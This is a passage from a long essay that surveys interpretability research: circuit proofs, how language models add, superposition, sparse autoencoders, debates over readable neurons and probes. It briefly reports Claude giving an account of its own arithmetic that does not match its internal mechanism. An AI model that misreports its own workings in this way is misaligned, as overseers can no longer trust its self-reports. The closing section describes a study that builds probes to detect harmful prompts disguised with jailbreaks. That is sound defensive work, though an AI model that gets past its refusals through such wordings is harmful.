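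Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on networks from 151 random starts. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees. This supports the taste for short explanations under an unusually strict test, because a researcher's generous judgment cannot make a proof valid.

The same experiments also showed a limitation of short explanations. After Gross and colleagues described the attention pattern with a simple formula, small errors with no visible structure remained. Suppose there are 100 of them, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are random, they usually add up to around 0.1 or less. A short proof can't check every sign, so it has to allow for the worst-case total of 1. These allowances accumulate from step to step, and the guarantee can become too weak to be useful even when the explanation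 is essentially right. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the test to the dispute over card shuffling. They found that the network uses small sets of vectors, and that the matrices from representation theory only rearrange the vectors within each set. These rearrangements also sort the operations into cosets, so each earlier account had described part of the mechanism. The combined account gave a proof that took about a third as long as checking every case. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone.

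That is a good result for a unified explanation, though more than half of the networks lack the 95% guarantee. Accumulated errors could also make a proof fail, so a failed proof does not show that an explanation is false.

### Simplified copies that break

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Dan Friedman and colleagues (2024) studied how simplified models behave when conditions change. They trained transformers on controlled tasks such as matching nested brackets and completing computer code. They then made simplified copies of the kind researchers often use to see what a network is doing, for instance by keeping only the main directions of variation in the network's activity or by grouping similar patterns together.

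The simplified copies matched the original networks closely on inputs like those in training, but less closely on new kinds of input, such as brackets nested more deeply than in any training example. In some cases the copy failed on new structure that the original network handled correctly, so a researcher who trusted the copy would have underestimated the network.

An Occam bound would not cover these new kinds of input. A simplification keeps what varies most in the data at hand, so it may drop a part of the network that hardly matters there but is essential for other inputs. Nanda and colleagues didn't face this problem because their modular addition task has only 12,769 possible inputs, all of which they could check, but nobody can list every possible input to a language model.

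### How language models add

Language models learn addition from general training text, without anyone designing them for it. Several groups have studied how the models add, and their results seem at first to disagree.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms: Language Models Solve Math With a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules rather than following a general algorithm. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied several open models, including Llama 3. To find the parts that mattered, they replaced a model's internal activity on one sum with its activity on another and checked whether the answer changed. A small share of the neurons accounted for most of the effect. Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns in the numbers. One might respond when the answer is between 150 and 180, another when a number in the question is even. Each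 neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer gets the highest total. Switching off the neurons whose patterns matched a given sum reduced accuracy on that sum more than switching off the same number of other neurons.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) reached a neater conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*: three open models, tested on sums of whole numbers below 100, represent numbers on a helix, the shape of a spring. Position along the helix gives a number's size, and position around it gives the remainder after dividing by a fixed period. The models seem to use periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The researchers tested this by replacing a number's internal representation with one rebuilt from the helix formula, and the models largely kept their preference for the right answer. They proposed that the models add with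 a version of the clock, but said they did not know exactly how the models combine the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does individual sums. Anthropic's researchers built a more readable replacement for parts of the model, used it to map which features influenced which others, and checked the main links by intervening on the original model. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimated that the answer was near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it had to end in 5. Only 95 fits both. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it gave a tidy, familiar explanation that didn't match what they had found inside the model: the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1.

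The three findings conflict less than their titles suggest, partly because the researchers studied different models and measured different things. Kantamneni and Tegmark described how a model stores a number, Nikankin and colleagues described what single neurons respond to, and Anthropic described how information flows during one calculation. A number's position along the helix gives an estimate of its size, and its position around the helix's period-10 circle gives its final digit. Those two positions could provide the information for a neuron that responds to answers between 90 and 100, or to answers ending in 5. Combining them also resembles McCracken and colleagues' bands, in which several loose constraints overlap at a single answer.

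They do disagree about whether a compact rule connects the inputs to the total. Kantamneni and Tegmark think one probably does, while Nikankin and colleagues think there are only many partial rules. Anthropic's map is closer to the second view, since the path for final digits worked like a memorised table of single-digit sums. On current evidence, language models store numbers neatly but combine them rather messily. Researchers could test the two accounts further by using each to predict which sums a single model will get wrong, since misreading a helix should produce different mistakes from lacking a heuristic.

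Anthropic's method also has a selection problem. The company's researchers said it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so addition may be one of the tidier things Claude does.

### A circuit for a missing name

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, Mary. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, does this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, places their result among the early work that extended the study of circuits from image networks to language models.

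Wang and colleagues summarize the model's method in three steps: find the names, rule out any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. The circuit that carries out these steps is more complicated. It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the units that move information between words, and the researchers sorted them into seven types. Nobody would have predicted from the summary that some heads work against the right answer, or that others are backups, which do little until someone switches off the heads that normally copy the name, and then take over.

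When the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Such a figure depends on the test. A researcher can set the other parts to zero, to their average, or to their values on a different sentence, and can cut whole heads or only the connections between them. An average taken over similar sentences still carries the information that a name comes next, so it does not fully switch a part off. Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders (2024) compared these choices in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and found that the method considerably changed the scores of published circuits and also affected which circuit was best.

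There may also be no single right circuit. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on tasks such as deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The networks were so small that the researchers could list every possible explanation. For the same network, they found many circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. A single circuit often had several interpretations that fitted equally well, and more than one algorithm could pass when they tested algorithms by intervening on the network.

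If 50 explanations pass every available test, a researcher will probably publish the most attractive one, even though the tests don't show whether the others are worse. This is a problem for anyone who relies on taste. The explanations may still be useful, though. Some may differ only in wording, as two correct proofs of a theorem can. Others would give different predictions for a larger network or different inputs, so researchers could tell them apart with more experiments.

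### When simplicity should count

Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote *Evaluating Explanations* partly because the dispute over card shuffling had left researchers with two plausible accounts and no agreed way to choose between them. They distinguish explanatory values, the qualities researchers like in an explanation, from explanatory virtues, the qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. In these terms, critics of researchers' taste argue that its explanatory values are no longer explanatory virtues.

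Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to be valid before they compare virtues. It must refer to real parts of the network, give a step-by-step causal account, and make predictions that could turn out false. This rules out the shortest description of Nanda's network, which is that it returns (a + b) mod 113. That description predicts almost every answer but doesn't describe how the network finds them. A record of every calculation the network performs is valid and perfectly accurate, but they still count it as a poor explanation because it compresses nothing and treats every input separately.

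They also separate three kinds of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation assumes, conciseness is its description length, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. For example, a full table of answers for addition modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits to write out, but a one-line program can generate it.

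For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, simplicity matters most alongside two other virtues. An explanation is fruitful if it predicts things that its authors had not seen when they proposed it. It is hard to vary if any small change makes it worse, which they express by saying that it should be at a local peak of

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data. If both terms are in bits, an exception that takes 20 bits to state is worth adding only if it improves the fit by more than 20 bits. The pizza formula is the clock formula multiplied by one extra factor, for the distance between the two numbers. That factor takes a few symbols and raised the variation explained from 75% to 99%, so the longer formula deserved to win.

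This is a sensible rule for choosing between explanations, but it gives simplicity a modest role. Being short doesn't help an explanation that fails an intervention. Simplicity counts when two valid accounts have passed the same tests, or when someone proposes an exception to an account that already works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe simplicity is also a sign of truth, but that is an empirical question about networks. The disputes over clocks and cosets don't settle it, because new predictions and proofs decided them and did not reliably favor the shorter account.

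### How often the neat account was right

None of the neat explanations of these tasks turned out to be complete, but most were partly correct. Researchers correctly identified the overall strategy or how the network stored information, then had to revise their account of the intermediate steps or found parts that the summary had missed. A few explanations were false. The clock was false for the network with fixed attention, the exact remainder theorem for McCracken and colleagues' networks, and carrying the 1 for Claude.

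That record probably makes neat explanations look more successful than they are, because researchers chose tasks that they expected to understand and were more likely to publish when they succeeded. But the corrections came quickly. Researchers challenged both the clock and the representation-theory accounts within a year, often by retraining the same networks, whereas astronomers took much longer to give up circular orbits.

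It is less clear how well findings from small networks apply to large ones. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two versions of the hypothesis that different networks learn the same things. In the strong version, networks trained in similar ways contain the same circuits. In the weak version, they share principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. Their results supported only the weak version, because the choice of matrices varied between random starts. If that holds generally, researchers can use a small network for ideas about what to look for in a large one, but they still have to examine the large one.

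Addition gives some support for this. Nanda and colleagues found circles in a tiny network, which led other researchers to look for circles in language models with billions of parameters and find them. But the circles in the language models had periods such as 10 and 100, which suit decimal numbers rather than an arbitrary modulus, and the step that combines the numbers looked much less tidy.

Network size has mixed effects. McCracken and colleagues found that neurons followed a single clean wave more closely in wider layers, but in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, deeper networks were less likely to use circles. Large language models are both wider and deeper than these networks, and they also learn thousands of tasks at once, so parts that serve one task may serve others too. Nanda and colleagues noted that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a task that a single circuit could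 solve. Three years later, Barez and colleagues still consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can detect the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss.

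## Evidence on what neurons and features in large models represent

Before researchers can trace a circuit through a large model, they have to choose the circuit's basic unit. The neuron is the obvious choice, but researchers' confidence that neurons mean anything fell sharply after 2020 and has partly returned in 2026.

### The neuron for cats and cars

In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, which argued that people could understand an image-recognition network by studying its neurons and the connections between them. Their example was InceptionV1, which Google had built in 2014. Some of its neurons responded to recognizable features, such as curves at a particular angle, but others were puzzling. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the description of the most famous one: "one neuron that responds to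 cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs".

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to have several unrelated meanings. If such neurons are common, nobody can tell from one neuron firing whether the input shows a cat or a car. An early sign of this problem came in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found single neurons in vision models no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons, according to the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. In 2020 Geva and colleagues counted an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

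### Superposition

In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed an explanation called superposition. In their account, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features' directions overlap, where a direction is a particular pattern of activity across several neurons.

Two neurons are enough to show the geometry. Plot the first neuron's output along one axis and the second's along the other. Two features can have directions at right angles and never interfere. To fit five, space their directions evenly around a circle, 72° apart, like the corners of a pentagon. The network can check for a feature by measuring how far the current activity extends in that feature's direction. If only "dog" is active, at strength 1, the measurements are:

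- dog: 1
- the two neighbouring features: cos 72° = 0.31 each
- the two features further round: cos 144° = −0.81 each

Subtracting 0.31 and setting anything negative to zero leaves 0.69 for "dog" and zero for the others, so two neurons have correctly identified which of five features is active. The scheme can fail when two features are active at once. If "dog" and "heart" are two corners apart, with "apple" between them, activating both gives 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for "apple", so the network would wrongly detect an apple.

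Overlap therefore helps only if features are rarely active together. If each of the five features is independently active on 1% of inputs, two or more will be active together on about 0.1% of inputs, which may be acceptable in exchange for representing three extra features. If each is active on 20% of inputs, two or more will be active together on about 26%. Larger groups of neurons can represent many more features with little overlap, because random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.03.

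Superposition was an elegant explanation. A single trade-off, between capacity and interference, explained why individual neurons looked hard to interpret and implied that the model had clearer features underlying them. Astral Codex Ten's subtitle for the idea described a bigger AI inside every AI.

But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and only two features. "Cat" raises the activation of both neurons, while "car" raises the first and lowers the second. The first neuron fires for both cats and cars, yet the two features don't overlap because their directions are at right angles.

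### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, researchers need a way to recover the features from the neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train for this purpose. As *Methodological disaster zone* explains, it turns the model's activity into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original activity from that list. In symbols, if x is the activity of one layer,

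f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry in f is the strength of one candidate feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Nobody tells the autoencoder which features to look for. Gradient descent adjusts W, D, b and c to reduce the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term measures how much the reconstruction differs from the original. The second penalizes every active feature, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Designers also fix the length of D's columns, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the columns long and the strengths tiny.

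For example, suppose two neurons have activities of 0.6 and 0.8. A dictionary could describe this with one feature for each neuron, at strengths 0.6 and 0.8, for a penalty of 1.4λ. If the dictionary also has a feature that points in exactly the direction (0.6, 0.8), that feature alone at strength 1 gives the same reconstruction for a penalty of only λ. Training favours the second description, and with enough text it should find directions that recur.

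The penalty also distorts the feature strengths. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when that feature has a strength of 0.95 instead of 1, because adding the last 0.05 would increase the penalty more than it reduced the error. A feature whose true strength is 0.05 or less is set to zero. Many later autoencoders avoid this by fixing the number of active features instead of penalizing their strength.

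The first results were encouraging. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers applied the method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found features that people could name, including one for God. The median neuron, by contrast, scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which meant that the person rating it couldn't form any hypothesis about what it represented. In 2024 the company trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Some features responded to the same idea in several languages and in images, although the researchers had trained the autoencoders only on text. When they strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model described itself as the bridge.

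That intervention is good evidence that at least one direction had roughly the meaning given by its label, but weaker evidence that the whole model consists of such features. Researchers had in effect built a preference for short explanations into their method, because the loss rewards descriptions with few active parts. The features would therefore come out sparse even if the model's own computation were organised differently.

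### New datasets and random weights

A neuron's label is unreliable when it rests on a narrow set of examples. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT. These sentences had an obvious theme in one body of text but a different theme in another. Suppose a neuron responds to a person's name followed by a date. A researcher who looked only at film reviews might call it an actor neuron, while one who looked only at court reports might call it a judge neuron, and each label would fit every example that researcher had seen.

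Another check is to run the same method on a network that has learned nothing. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this with saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer. When they replaced the trained weights with random ones, some popular kinds of map barely changed. These maps still outlined the object, mostly because they were picking out edges in the image. Such a map could look convincing without revealing anything about what the network had learned.

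Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. When researchers trained them on language models with random weights, the resulting features scored about as well on the usual interpretability tests as features from trained models. One possible reason is that text itself has structure. Even a random network gives the same word the same starting pattern every time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. Some features in trained models clearly come from learned computation, but the usual average scores don't separate them from the rest.

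In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. The true features of real models are unknown, so a failure on this scale could go unnoticed there.

Researchers have also never eliminated the reconstruction error. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing a model's activity with an autoencoder's version disturbed its predictions more than a random change of the same size. The error must therefore contain things the model uses, so researchers can't ignore it as random noise. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's suggestion that much of a neural network may be the equivalent of unobservable dark matter.

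The preference for few active features can even create false exceptions, an effect researchers call absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words beginning with S and another for "snake". Both apply to "snake", but training can reduce the penalty on active features by making the snake feature also represent the initial S and leaving the first feature off. The first feature then seems to mean "begins with S, unless the word is snake".

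By 2025 much of the early enthusiasm had faded. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams produced different maps of the same model, and that a feature labelled "God" might fire on any passage expressing awe or on text unrelated to religion. The maps also generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies.

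### Circuits in plain neurons

While autoencoders were losing favour, some researchers went back to studying neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that earlier studies had compared autoencoder features with neurons unfairly. In a language model, each neuron's output multiplies a fixed list of numbers belonging to that neuron, and the layer adds the resulting lists together. The earlier studies had used the entries of this total, each of which mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own outputs instead, the circuits they found were about a hundred times smaller.

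Their test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to that preference, kept the neurons with the largest estimates, and set the others to their average values. They then measured

faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with nothing) / (preference with the whole model − preference with nothing)

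where "nothing" means that every neuron has its average value. If the whole model's preference is 4, averaging everything reduces it to 0, and the circuit alone gives 3.8, then faithfulness is 95%. They also ran the test in reverse, averaging only the circuit, to see whether the preference disappeared.

About 200 of the model's neurons, out of around 459,000 judging by its layer sizes, gave nearly perfect results on both tests, on sentences that the researchers hadn't used to choose the neurons. This circuit was about as small as the best one built from autoencoder features, even though the autoencoder circuits had the advantage of being able to include the reconstruction error as one of their parts. Part of the improvement came from a better way of estimating each neuron's contribution. With the older method, neurons still did somewhat worse than features.

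Even a circuit as small as 200 neurons could control an answer without any of the neurons having a clear meaning. Arora and colleagues did find small groups of neurons that handled recognisable steps in a second task, where the model has to identify a city's state and then name that state's capital. One such step was finding the state, and altering the neurons changed the answer. Both tasks are simple, though, and the sentences in the first task all came from four templates.

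### Cammarata's rereading

In October 2026 Cammarata, then at Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay retracting much of what he had helped persuade the field to believe. He argues that most neurons were readable all along and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the muddle in InceptionV1.

Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes a researcher who began with a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. He had studied the model for thousands of hours before he asked what the two might have in common, and he then found an answer in about five seconds. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. He now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. Pool-table corners and bullet-train noses also activate it, and rounded shapes reduce its activity. A revision on 30 October added that the neuron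 still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

Reinterpreting one neuron would not be enough to reject a general theory. Cammarata's stronger evidence comes from retraining the network. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. He kept the size and training images the same but made ordinary design improvements of the kind engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. He then found 99–100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret.

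Cammarata also trained versions of the network that differed in size by a factor of 300. If superposition were the main reason that single neurons respond to unrelated things, the smaller networks should have packed unrelated things together for lack of room. Instead, he found broader concepts in them. A small network might have one neuron for all kinds of cars, while a large one had separate neurons for different types. This was a proper test of the theory, and the result counts against it. Image networks with a limited set of categories may have less need for superposition than language models, which have to handle a vast number of rare names and facts.

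Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" to explain neurons that still seem to have several meanings: a neuron acquires related meanings one after another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" as well, and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detects an arbitrary mixture of text.

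### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. In a project he had started at OpenAI in 2023, only 1.7% of neurons were judged interpretable. People have compared the two figures, but Zvi Mowshowitz warns in his newsletter, thezvi, that they don't measure the same thing.

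The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. A language model described each neuron, then used the description to predict the neuron's activity on new text. The score measured how well the predictions matched the actual activity, so a neuron could score poorly because it had no clear meaning or because the description was poor. The new figure comes from better tools and a newer model, and it measures whether a pole has one main function rather than how well a description predicts activity.

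Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately also raises the number of successes. A neuron whose positive pole responds to cats and whose negative pole responds to tax law counts as two successes, although it responds to two unrelated things. If 90% of poles respond to a single thing and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have two such poles, and the two may still respond to different things.

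Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL itself.

| Study | Model | Sample | Judged readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | 307,200 neurons | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | about 70% with one main meaning |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | preliminary audits | about 90% of poles with one main job |

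Most of the increase therefore appears within the same model. A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of only about four percentage points, which is too small to explain the increase. The neurons in GPT-2 XL haven't changed since 2023, so the increase must come from changes in the tools, the criteria or both, but we can't tell which from these figures.

Neel Nanda leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, and his study of modular addition found numbers represented as points on circles. He thinks the criteria matter a great deal, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports his view that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He called the work interesting, but not a significant update to the big picture.

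Cammarata partly agrees about the 90% number. He says it depends on where one draws the line between one thing and two, and on how many weak activations one includes. His Titanic neuron, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He gave a number because early readers felt lost without one, but he thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more. That is reasonable, but it makes 90% a poor number to rely on. Even "iy" and "do it yourself" might count as two meanings or one, depending on how strict the judge is.

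### Predicting what a neuron will do

A looser definition would matter less if the resulting descriptions made accurate predictions. Goodfire's companion study, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this on a newer Qwen model. Software agents wrote a short description of each neuron. A judge model then used the description to predict which passages would make the neuron fire, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The descriptions also let the researchers write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a body of text 10 billion tokens long. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

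The last result is impressive, because a description that merely summarised old examples would be unlikely to produce new ones that work better. The 95% figure is less informative than it looks. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. Only about 2% of the passages the judge flags in ordinary text would then make the neuron fire.

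In another test, Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron and replaced its activity with values that a model had predicted from the neuron's description. The predicted values repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off that such a replacement could repair. The test covered only strong activations, where descriptions work best.

Tigges and colleagues defend the focus on strong activations by showing that weak ones matter little. When they removed the weakest 92.2% on each run, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Even that rise may not be trivial, because if loss falls in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.05, a plausible figure for language models, it cancels out a 1.8-fold increase in computation. They also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

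Their appendix has a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes. Rare responses like this are easy to miss. If one in 1,000 of a neuron's firings is for a second concept, someone who checks 100 random firings has about a 90% chance of missing it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes the related objection that a network's readability depends on the text researchers test it with. This was also the problem with BERT, and better descriptions haven't solved it. People want interpretability largely to understand what models do in unfamiliar situations, and ordinary text contains few of those.

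### What neurons contribute

The work so far has mainly examined what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to the model's output when it fires. A neuron's inputs and its effect on the output can look very different. One neuron in a version of Llama fires in connection with the password-cracking program John the Ripper and with the author of the fourth Gospel. It seems polysemantic judging by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of its inputs hadn't mentioned John.

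Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were spread over many neurons, so changing one neuron seldom made the model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved were generally related to the fact.

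The 1% figure supports Cammarata, but it measures something narrower than whether each neuron has one meaning. It counts cases where two concepts appear together, so a neuron that served one purpose in a recipe and another in a contract could still score well. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) study the weights alone, without running the model on any text. They look for directions that strongly favour a few words and leave most others near zero, which tends to happen when a direction has one coherent meaning. Their method splits single neurons into several such parts. If the parts are closely related, Cammarata would say the neuron has one job with offshoots, while Nanda might say it has several jobs.

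Anthropic has not settled on one view either. Its study *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still treats neurons as polysemantic and attributes this to superposition.

### Readable but not compact

Cammarata says of deep learning in general that "the simple thing at absurd scale beats the clever one", and he expects the same of interpretability. There, the simple approach is to inspect every neuron, mostly using software agents, while the clever one was superposition together with the autoencoders meant to undo it. If he is right, the bitter lesson applies to interpretability too, and simple inspection at scale has beaten an elegant theory that many able people believed.

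A network in which most neurons had a nameable job would be readable, however. It would count against Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument that large models are too complex for people to understand from the parts up, and against the strongest reading of Sutton's remark about irredeemable complexity. It would do least to weaken the version of the argument against taste that says only that researchers shouldn't expect a short account.

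Describing each of Llama 3.1 8B's 459,000 neurons in twenty words would take about 9 million words, or 55 megabytes. That is about 300 times smaller than the model's weights, which take up around 16 gigabytes, but 55,000 times larger than the one-kilobyte paragraph that Hendrycks and Hiscott thought impossible. The list would also leave out how the neurons combine and what the attention heads do. Nobody would read the whole list, but people and software could look things up in it.

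The account of a single behaviour can be much shorter. At the same rate of 20 words per neuron, describing the 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement would take 4,000 words. Whether an explanation of a network can be compact therefore depends on how much of the network it has to cover.

Other researchers doubt that naming neurons provides much understanding. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, cites the view of Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. It also reports that Potts defends interpretability but considers the essay little more than a hunch. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because correct labels for individual neurons may not reveal what the neurons do in combination. Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms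 part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks.

Superposition remains a viable theory. In Llama 3.1 8B, 459,000 neurons add their contributions to a shared list of 4,096 numbers, a space in which at most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another. Unless neurons in groups of a hundred or more contribute nearly the same thing, their contributions must overlap. Even if each neuron had a single clear meaning, the model could still store overlapping features in the space between the layers. Cammarata's evidence counts against the theory's claim that unrelated concepts share a neuron, which had made interpreting individual neurons seem hopeless.

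His own theory is also elegant. He argues that networks learn by one principle, whereas the superposition theory required a second that takes over when a network runs out of neurons. A researcher who preferred the theory with fewer principles would have backed him from the start, so the episode is hard to use as evidence against a taste for simplicity.

### Telling a real concept from an invented one

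Cammarata says that calling a neuron polysemantic is often more a claim about the observer than about the neuron, because it means only that nobody has found a good explanation yet. Calling a neuron clean can also be more a claim about the observer, because any two things have something in common and a person determined to find it usually will. In experiments by Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, people who were trying to explain a set of examples held on to patterns that had exceptions.

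Some of the essay's unifying concepts are more trustworthy than others. In one model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired on words with "pr", on scrambled-looking characters in web addresses, and on some Bengali text. When he decoded the web addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words in both. The decoding could easily have produced something else, so this was a real test of the concept. The concept "do it yourself" is less trustworthy, because short chains of association connect almost any two phrases.

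The best pictures for testing the two descriptions of the cat-and-car neuron are those for which they predict different responses. A V-shape detector should fire for a V that is neither a cat nor a car but not for a cat curled up in a ball, and a cat-and-car detector should do the opposite. Cammarata's examples of the pool table and the bullet train support the V-shape description, but the revision of 30 October suggests that cats and cars may still matter in their own right. Researchers could settle this by drawing plain Vs, rounding off cats' ears in photographs, and testing how well "V shape", "cat or car" and a combination of the two predict the neuron's responses to the same pictures. They should write the descriptions down before they see the results.

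A control could measure how easily observers invent connections. Researchers would take two neurons with clear, unrelated meanings, such as bridges and sarcasm, and mix their top examples so that they seem to come from one neuron. The same people or agents would then describe these fakes alongside real neurons, without being told which are real. If they found a satisfying single concept for most of the fakes, the 90% figure would be very weak evidence that real neurons represent single concepts. If they found one for 90% of real neurons and only 5% of fakes, Nanda's objection would be much weaker.

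A neuron's connections can also help show whether it is a genuine V detector. If it is, it should get its input from the same earlier neurons whether the picture shows a cat or a car, and later layers should use its output in the same way. If signals for cats and cars reach it by separate routes, and switching off one route leaves the other working, then the neuron has two functions, even if cats and cars seem to share a V shape. To test recursive generalization, researchers could show someone the finished neuron's meanings, ask which came first, and check the answer against copies of the model saved during training. If the chain is real, the meanings should have appeared in the predicted order, from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself".

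## Comparisons of readable tools with simpler and trained alternatives

Controls like these could show whether a neuron's label is right. Researchers have also judged readable descriptions of networks the way hand-crafted chess programs were judged, by performance on a task set in advance. Since 2025 several teams have compared tools that produce readable concepts with simpler tools that don't. Others have trained language models to write the explanations.

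### Probes and steering vectors

At each layer, a language model represents the text it is reading as a list of several thousand numbers, h. A linear probe for a concept such as baseball, like the probes for chess concepts in AlphaZero, scores the text as w · h + b, where training on labelled examples sets the list w and the constant b. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also uses a simpler method, difference in means, where w is the average h on texts about the concept minus the average h on other texts.

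Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which average (3, 1) on texts about baseball and (1, 2) on other texts. Then w is (2, −1). A new text with activity (2.5, 1) scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 = 4, which is closer to the baseball average's score of 5 than to the other average's score of 0.

Researchers can also use the same list as a steering vector by adding it to the model's activity while the model writes. Adding (2, −1) to the average for other texts gives the average for baseball texts. Later layers then receive the activity that a text about baseball would normally produce, and the model tends to mention baseball.

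A linear probe is a simple method, but nobody can interpret its thousands of numbers. A sparse autoencoder takes far more work to train, but it produces a dictionary of features that people can label. Researchers would therefore favour the probe if they value simple methods, but the autoencoder if they value readable results.

### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and expected readability to help when conditions changed. Restricting a probe to a few meaningful features should make it rely on the concept itself, rather than on the accidents of training data that a probe using thousands of numbers may pick up.

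Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the team's test of this idea in March 2025. They trained probes to detect users who wanted something harmful, using 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Some were harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's refusals. Others were harmless but looked harmful, such as a dangerous request quoted only to ask how many words it contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with types of jailbreak and harmful-looking harmless prompt that were not in the training data.

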